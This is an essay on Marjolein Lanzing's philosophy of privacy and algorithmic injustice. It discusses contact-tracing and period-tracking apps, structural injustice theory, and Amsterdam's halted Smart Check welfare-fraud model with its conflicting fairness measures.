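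By October, many participants were tired and wanted governments to do more. They often criticized the public applause for nurses, which cost nothing and had not led to better pay. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that help between individuals does not last without institutions to support it. Help also declined partly because older people had started doing their own shopping again, as some participants pointed out. The sample was not random, so the study cannot show how common these attitudes were in any country.

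The study also suggests a limit to what an app could contribute. Sharon notes that human contact tracers identify contacts and also check whether people in quarantine have food and someone to look after their children. The interviewees missed this kind of institutional support, which a phone notification does not provide.

*Normative positions towards COVID-19 contact-tracing apps* (Lucivero, Marelli and colleagues, 2022), a companion article that Lanzing also co-wrote, deals with the apps directly. It uses the 349 interviews from the first round, 282 of which touched on digital tracing, and describes five positions: opposition, doubt that the apps would work, careful weighing of both sides, resignation and support. One person could express several of these in the same conversation. The interviews took place in April and early May 2020, so most people were judging an app they had not yet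 seen.

Some opponents admitted that companies such as Facebook could already track them, but they objected more to a government app because it felt imposed. For many of them, privacy stood for a democratic society in which the state does not constantly watch its citizens. Much like Lanzing, they used the word to mean more than the safe storage of data.

### Period-tracking apps after Roe v Wade

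On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v Wade, its 1973 ruling that the constitution protected a right to abortion. Activists urged women to delete their period-tracking apps. A prosecutor might take several missed periods followed by a new one as a sign of an abortion, although a miscarriage or a hormonal condition can produce the same record.

In *Our Bodies, Our Data, Our Choices*, Lanzing (2025) uses this case to answer those who want to look "beyond privacy", especially Sharon. Before the ruling, critics of period apps had mostly worried about companies. The games company Activision Blizzard, for example, had offered its staff a dollar a day to use a set of family planning apps, an arrangement similar to the invented one between Charles and his employer. After the ruling, the state could demand records that companies had collected for commercial reasons. American rules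 on medical confidentiality gave little protection, because they do not cover data that users enter into such apps.

Lanzing draws on a selection of news reports, the expert statements in them and company posts, mostly from the days after the ruling. She searched well-known outlets, including The New York Times, The Guardian and the medical news site STAT, for coverage of the risks of period apps. She also looked at how the makers of popular apps responded. The experts include lawyers, a bioethicist and executives of health data companies, nearly all of them American. She says in a note that she does not intend an exhaustive overview.

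This shows which dangers and remedies some prominent commentators had in mind that summer, but not how widespread their views were, what users did or how often prosecutors sought data from apps. Articles about the risks of apps will also naturally focus on data, whatever their writers think about abortion rights.

Lanzing's main finding is that the debate reduced privacy to the protection of individuals' health data. She finds it remarkable that nobody explicitly mentioned decisional privacy, which is protection against unwanted interference in one's decisions, even though Roe v Wade had rested on it. One exception in her own material is an article in the marketing magazine The Drum, which she lists among her expert statements. It distinguishes the right to decide on an abortion from the protection of information about that decision. Her milder remark that decisional privacy had moved to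 the background is easier to defend.

### Why deleting or encrypting data is not enough

The remedies offered were largely technical. Flo announced an anonymous mode. Stardust promised encryption that would leave it with no period data to give the government, and rose to the top of Apple's American app store. Lanzing thinks such measures are important but calls them defensive.

Deleting one app leaves most of the evidence in place. Messages, searches, payments and the location of a phone outside a clinic can all reveal an abortion. A stronger law for health data alone would also leave these other records unprotected.

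Women who delete their data also give up the control that makes informational privacy valuable. Lanzing thinks women should be able to share data with the people they choose, including doctors and researchers. Medicine has long taken the male body as its standard, although women can show different signs of heart disease and respond differently to drugs. Researchers still know too little about menstruation and menopause. If women delete their records to hide from prosecutors, medicine may go on neglecting their health.

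Encryption protects only certain data on certain devices, and users have to trust a company to provide it. It also leaves each woman to defend herself. Lanzing made the same complaint about telling people to stop using fitness trackers, but the burden is more clearly unequal here, because poor women and women of colour suffer more from surveillance and find it harder to appeal to privacy rights.

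Her strongest argument is that even if every period app were perfectly secure, a woman in a state that bans abortion still could not lawfully decide whether to end her pregnancy. Data protection can help her hide that decision without giving her the right to make it. Lanzing therefore wants constitutions or federal laws to protect decisions and bodies as well as information. But American women had a constitutional protection of this kind until the Court removed it. Such a right is still worth more than a company's promise, though the chapter contains little about how to win it back.

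### How far Lanzing and Sharon disagree

Lanzing accepts much of what Sharon says about infrastructure. Commercial apps have turned patients into consumers, and their databases hold information that the police can request. She questions whether people should have to rely on corporations to protect them from the government. She also agrees that privacy should not monopolise criticism of technology. But she thinks it is right that privacy dominates the debate about period apps, provided that people understand it in all its dimensions. She objects that the critics treat it as data protection.

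Much of this disagreement is about what the word "privacy" means. Sharon was writing about a debate in which officials and experts discussed privacy mainly as a matter of encryption and storage, and Lanzing found the same narrow focus in 2022. Neither thinks that good encryption is enough to make a technology acceptable. If Sharon had written "data protection" wherever she warns against a focus on privacy, Lanzing could have agreed with most of her article.

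Sharon explains the wrong in the French case better than Lanzing does. Apple and Google refused to support the system that an elected government had chosen, and France had to run it without their help. They did not expose anyone's data or interfere in anyone's private choices. Even Lanzing's broad concept of privacy does not cover this refusal, because governments do not have privacy in her sense. She could reply, as she suggested in 2020, that citizens should be able to shape their own institutions. That is a good answer, but it appeals to democracy, and calling it privacy would add nothing.

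Lanzing has the better account of abortion because she starts from a person's authority over her own life, which explains why the decision belongs to the woman and not to her doctor. Sharon could extend her theory to abortion, since Walzer also objects when political power dominates other spheres, and a legislature that overrides doctors may be a case of this. But that argument would defend the standards of medicine without explaining why the woman should decide.

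They also differ on tactics. According to Radboud University, Digital Good found that a focus on privacy may help technology companies expand in health care. Stardust's success, which Lanzing reports, is consistent with this, although rising in an app store gives a small company little power over medicine. Lanzing would answer that companies can profit only from the narrow version of privacy, since none of them can sell a right to abortion. That answer depends on the public understanding the word in her broader sense. Officials in 2020 and app makers in 2022 mostly understood it in the narrow one. Lucivero and colleagues' interviews with opponents of tracing apps are evidence that some citizens already understand it more broadly.

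## Algorithmic discrimination and structural injustice

In her work on privacy, Lanzing mostly asks what companies and governments may know about people and how far they may steer them. But surveillance burdens some groups much more than others, including poor women and women of colour, as she noted in her chapter on period-tracking apps. This inequality is the main subject of her recent work on what she calls algorithmic surveillance technologies, such as facial recognition and software that predicts who is likely to commit fraud or crime.

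Algorithmic systems can discriminate without anyone intending it. If welfare officials have investigated migrants more often than other people, a program trained on the officials' files may flag migrants as suspicious. In *Algoritmische Rechtvaardigheid* ("Algorithmic Justice"), Lanzing (2024) argues that the usual remedies do not go far enough. She cites news reports about a Dutch student who filed a complaint over anti-cheating software and an American woman whom police arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match.

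### Correcting an algorithm or asking whether it is just

Engineers usually respond to such cases by "debiasing" the system, which means measuring how it treats different groups and changing its training data or settings until the results are more equal. Debiasing belongs to algorithmic fairness, the approach that treats discrimination as a property of an algorithm's data or outputs. Lanzing considers debiasing important, but she objects that it turns a social problem into a technical one and leaves existing power relations unchallenged.

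Suppose a manufacturer finds that its facial recognition software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, and fixes it. The police then use the improved software mainly in neighbourhoods where many migrants live. Fewer residents will be falsely matched, but the police can track all of them more effectively. Whether the residents are better off depends on what the police do with the software, which accuracy tests don't measure.

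Lanzing draws on the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in a 1980 essay that technologies can shift power even when they work as intended. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody had to plot against the small farmers for this to happen. Following Winner, Lanzing asks whether a technology is just, a question she thinks people neglect when they ask only how to make it work better.

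An engineer can calculate an error rate, but answering Winner's question requires a theory of justice. Lanzing looks for one in the work of philosophers who study structural injustice, which is disadvantage that institutions, norms and power relations produce without any one person or tool being at fault.

### Young and Naudts on structural injustice

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of structural injustice. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she can no longer afford. Everyone she deals with may have behaved lawfully and even kindly, but Sandy could still become homeless, and so could many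 others in her position.

Young had explained what is wrong with such structures in an earlier book, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She thought people should be able to develop and use their abilities, and to help decide the rules they live under. She called institutional obstacles to the first "oppression" and to the second "domination".

In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) applies these ideas to automated decisions. A fairness measure may show that a hiring algorithm distributes jobs evenly, but only at one moment and only among people who were in a position to apply. Naudts adds that automation lets organisations apply a category more uniformly, store it and reuse it elsewhere, which can spread an old prejudice further. His account also covers the people who build the systems, including data workers in poor countries who filter violent and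 sexual material for AI companies, often with little psychological support. Testing the finished product would not reveal these working conditions. Lanzing cites reporting on the same problem among Kenyan workers. For the theory itself, however, she cites the philosopher Sally Haslanger rather than Young, so she may not accept the details of Young's account.

A model can have equal error rates for two groups and still burden one more than the other. In an invented example, which is not Lanzing's, a city runs a fraud model on welfare recipients in two districts. The model scores 500 innocent people in district A and 100 in district B, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of them in each. The false-positive rate is the same in both districts, but the city will investigate 50 innocent people in A and only 10 in B.

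Every innocent person the model scores runs the same risk of a wrongful investigation, but the inequality arises earlier, when the city decides whom to score. If 1,000 innocent people live in each district, an innocent resident of A has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly investigated, compared with 1 per cent in B. Perhaps more people in A are poor and need welfare, or officials chose to check A more closely, and equalising the error rates would change neither of these.

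Lanzing wants to broaden the concept of discrimination to cover more of these patterns and the connections between them. But a court needs to identify a practice and someone responsible for it, and the broader the concept, the less it helps a claimant who wants a judge to stop a particular algorithm. It may be clearer to call the wider pattern unjust and keep "discrimination" for the narrower wrong.

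### Just Not Fair

Lanzing is developing her position in the Veni project "Just Not Fair". She plans to use three case studies to build a normative framework, a set of principles for assessing algorithmic surveillance technologies from the perspective of structural injustice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) announced the award in July 2025. The Dutch Research Council, which funds the project, gives each Veni winner up to €320,000.

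The public summary does not name the three cases. Lanzing's University of Amsterdam profile mentions fraud algorithms, policing algorithms and facial recognition, but as general examples of the technologies. The profile dates the grant 2025–2029, while the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis page *Veni Grant Marjolein Lanzing* gives 2026–2030. Neither page explains the difference, but the earlier dates may count from the award and the later ones from the start of the research.

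She also works with Katrin Schulz, who develops methods for measuring bias in language models. According to Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), they study how people conceive of algorithmic injustice and hope that clarifying the limits of the current conception will lead to more effective interventions.

The framework will have to distinguish better systems from worse ones. If it implies that every algorithm used in an unequal society is unjust, it will be of little help to an official choosing between two of them.

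### The case for measuring bias

Defenders of algorithmic fairness can answer Lanzing that people need protection now. Reforming a welfare system may take decades, while a city that corrects its model next month will spare some innocent people an investigation. Structural critics also need measurements, since they would struggle to show that a system's burdens are unequal without figures on whom it flags. Lanzing can accept all this, since she objects to treating the problem as solved once the figures look right.

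Dutch institutions have begun to consider the same question. In *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute, welcomes fairness methods but asks whether they are enough to detect and prevent discrimination in the legal sense. It commissioned Hilde Weerts's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) to find out. Amnesty International, whose view is closer to Lanzing's, describes risk profiling in *Automating Suspicion* (2026) as a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality.

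### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience is a good test of both views because the city made an unusually serious attempt to build a fair fraud model. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the model and persuaded the city to run their tests on real data. They describe the experiment in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

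City officials had good reason to be careful. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities had used a risk-profiling algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Officials wanted Smart Check to replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and sent high scorers to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of such investigations found nothing wrong. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

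The first version was still biased, though the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false-positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
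| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The measures conflict because the two groups had different proportions of applications that officials judged worth investigating. One can work out from the table that the proportion was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. If *p* is this proportion, *d* the false discovery rate and *t* the share of problem applications that the model catches, then

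false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *t*.

When the share of problem applications differs between two groups, a model cannot have the same false-positive rate, false discovery rate and true-positive rate for both, unless it never wrongly flags anyone. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this by saying that reducing one bias will always increase another. A city could equalise the false-positive rate and the false discovery rate together, but it would then miss a larger share of the problem applications in one group.

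The formula takes *p* as given, whereas someone following Lanzing's approach would ask where it comes from. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of the gap between 60 and 47 per cent may reflect how officials had judged people, and none of the four measures would show how much.

The city chose to equalise the false-positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the rest, and among the other applications they did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two nationality groups, but the difference in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised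 the city informally, had warned that even if the corrected model treated migrants as a whole fairly, it might still be unfair to some of them, such as migrant women.

The city tried the model on incoming applications from June to August 2023. It now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the earlier pattern. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November, the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

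Defenders of algorithmic fairness can point to much in the pilot that supports their view. City staff looked for bias, found it and ended the pilot before it affected many people. The same tests showed that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, which the city might otherwise never have learned. Part of the failure was also an ordinary technical mistake. The model's threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The failed pilot does not by itself prove Lanzing right, because a better model might have passed.

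Her argument applies better to how the city decided to go ahead. It had consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The members persuaded officials to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 they asked the city to end the experiment. They wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was disproportionate. The city continued anyway. Young would call this domination, because the people under scrutiny could suggest improvements to the model but not refuse it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the corrected version, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," although the good test result did not address the council's objection.

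Research on benefit recipients suggests that this objection is not unique to Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that this will not satisfy them if they have no say in whether to build the system.

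De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The suggestion is useful to anyone who takes Winner's question seriously, because it shows that answering it need not mean rejecting algorithms. A similar technique could help the people whom Smart Check put under suspicion.

However, ending the pilot did not make the screening just. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Structural critics must also examine the caseworkers, who belong to the same institution. A city spokesperson told the reporters that the national welfare system "creates distrust" and obliges municipalities to punish people, so Amsterdam could not remove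 the cause on its own. Until national law changes, a person or program has to screen the applications, and applicants benefit if the screening produces fewer mistakes. The city was right to measure bias, but it should not have treated a good result as sufficient reason to go ahead.

### Public roles and the debate about AI

Outside her research, Lanzing also takes part in decisions about technology. She sits on the board of Bits of Freedom and belongs to the Amsterdam Young Academy and to a taskforce on AI in education and research run by the University of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit. According to PublicSpaces, she is also on the programme council of her university's research theme Responsible Digital Transformations.

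Lanzing's clearest statement about AI as a whole is in *Algoritmische Rechtvaardigheid*, where she argues that the current hype distracts people from the existential problems AI has long caused, which she links to the history of social power. In debates about AI safety, "existential" normally refers to threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but Lanzing applies it to harms that already exist. She cites both a paper on those threats by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

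Her criticism is about where attention goes, so one can accept it and still worry about future systems. It also depends on whether concern about the future draws attention away from the present, which is hard to establish. In Amsterdam, at least, the council was debating Smart Check and journalists were investigating it in the same year that the open letter appeared.
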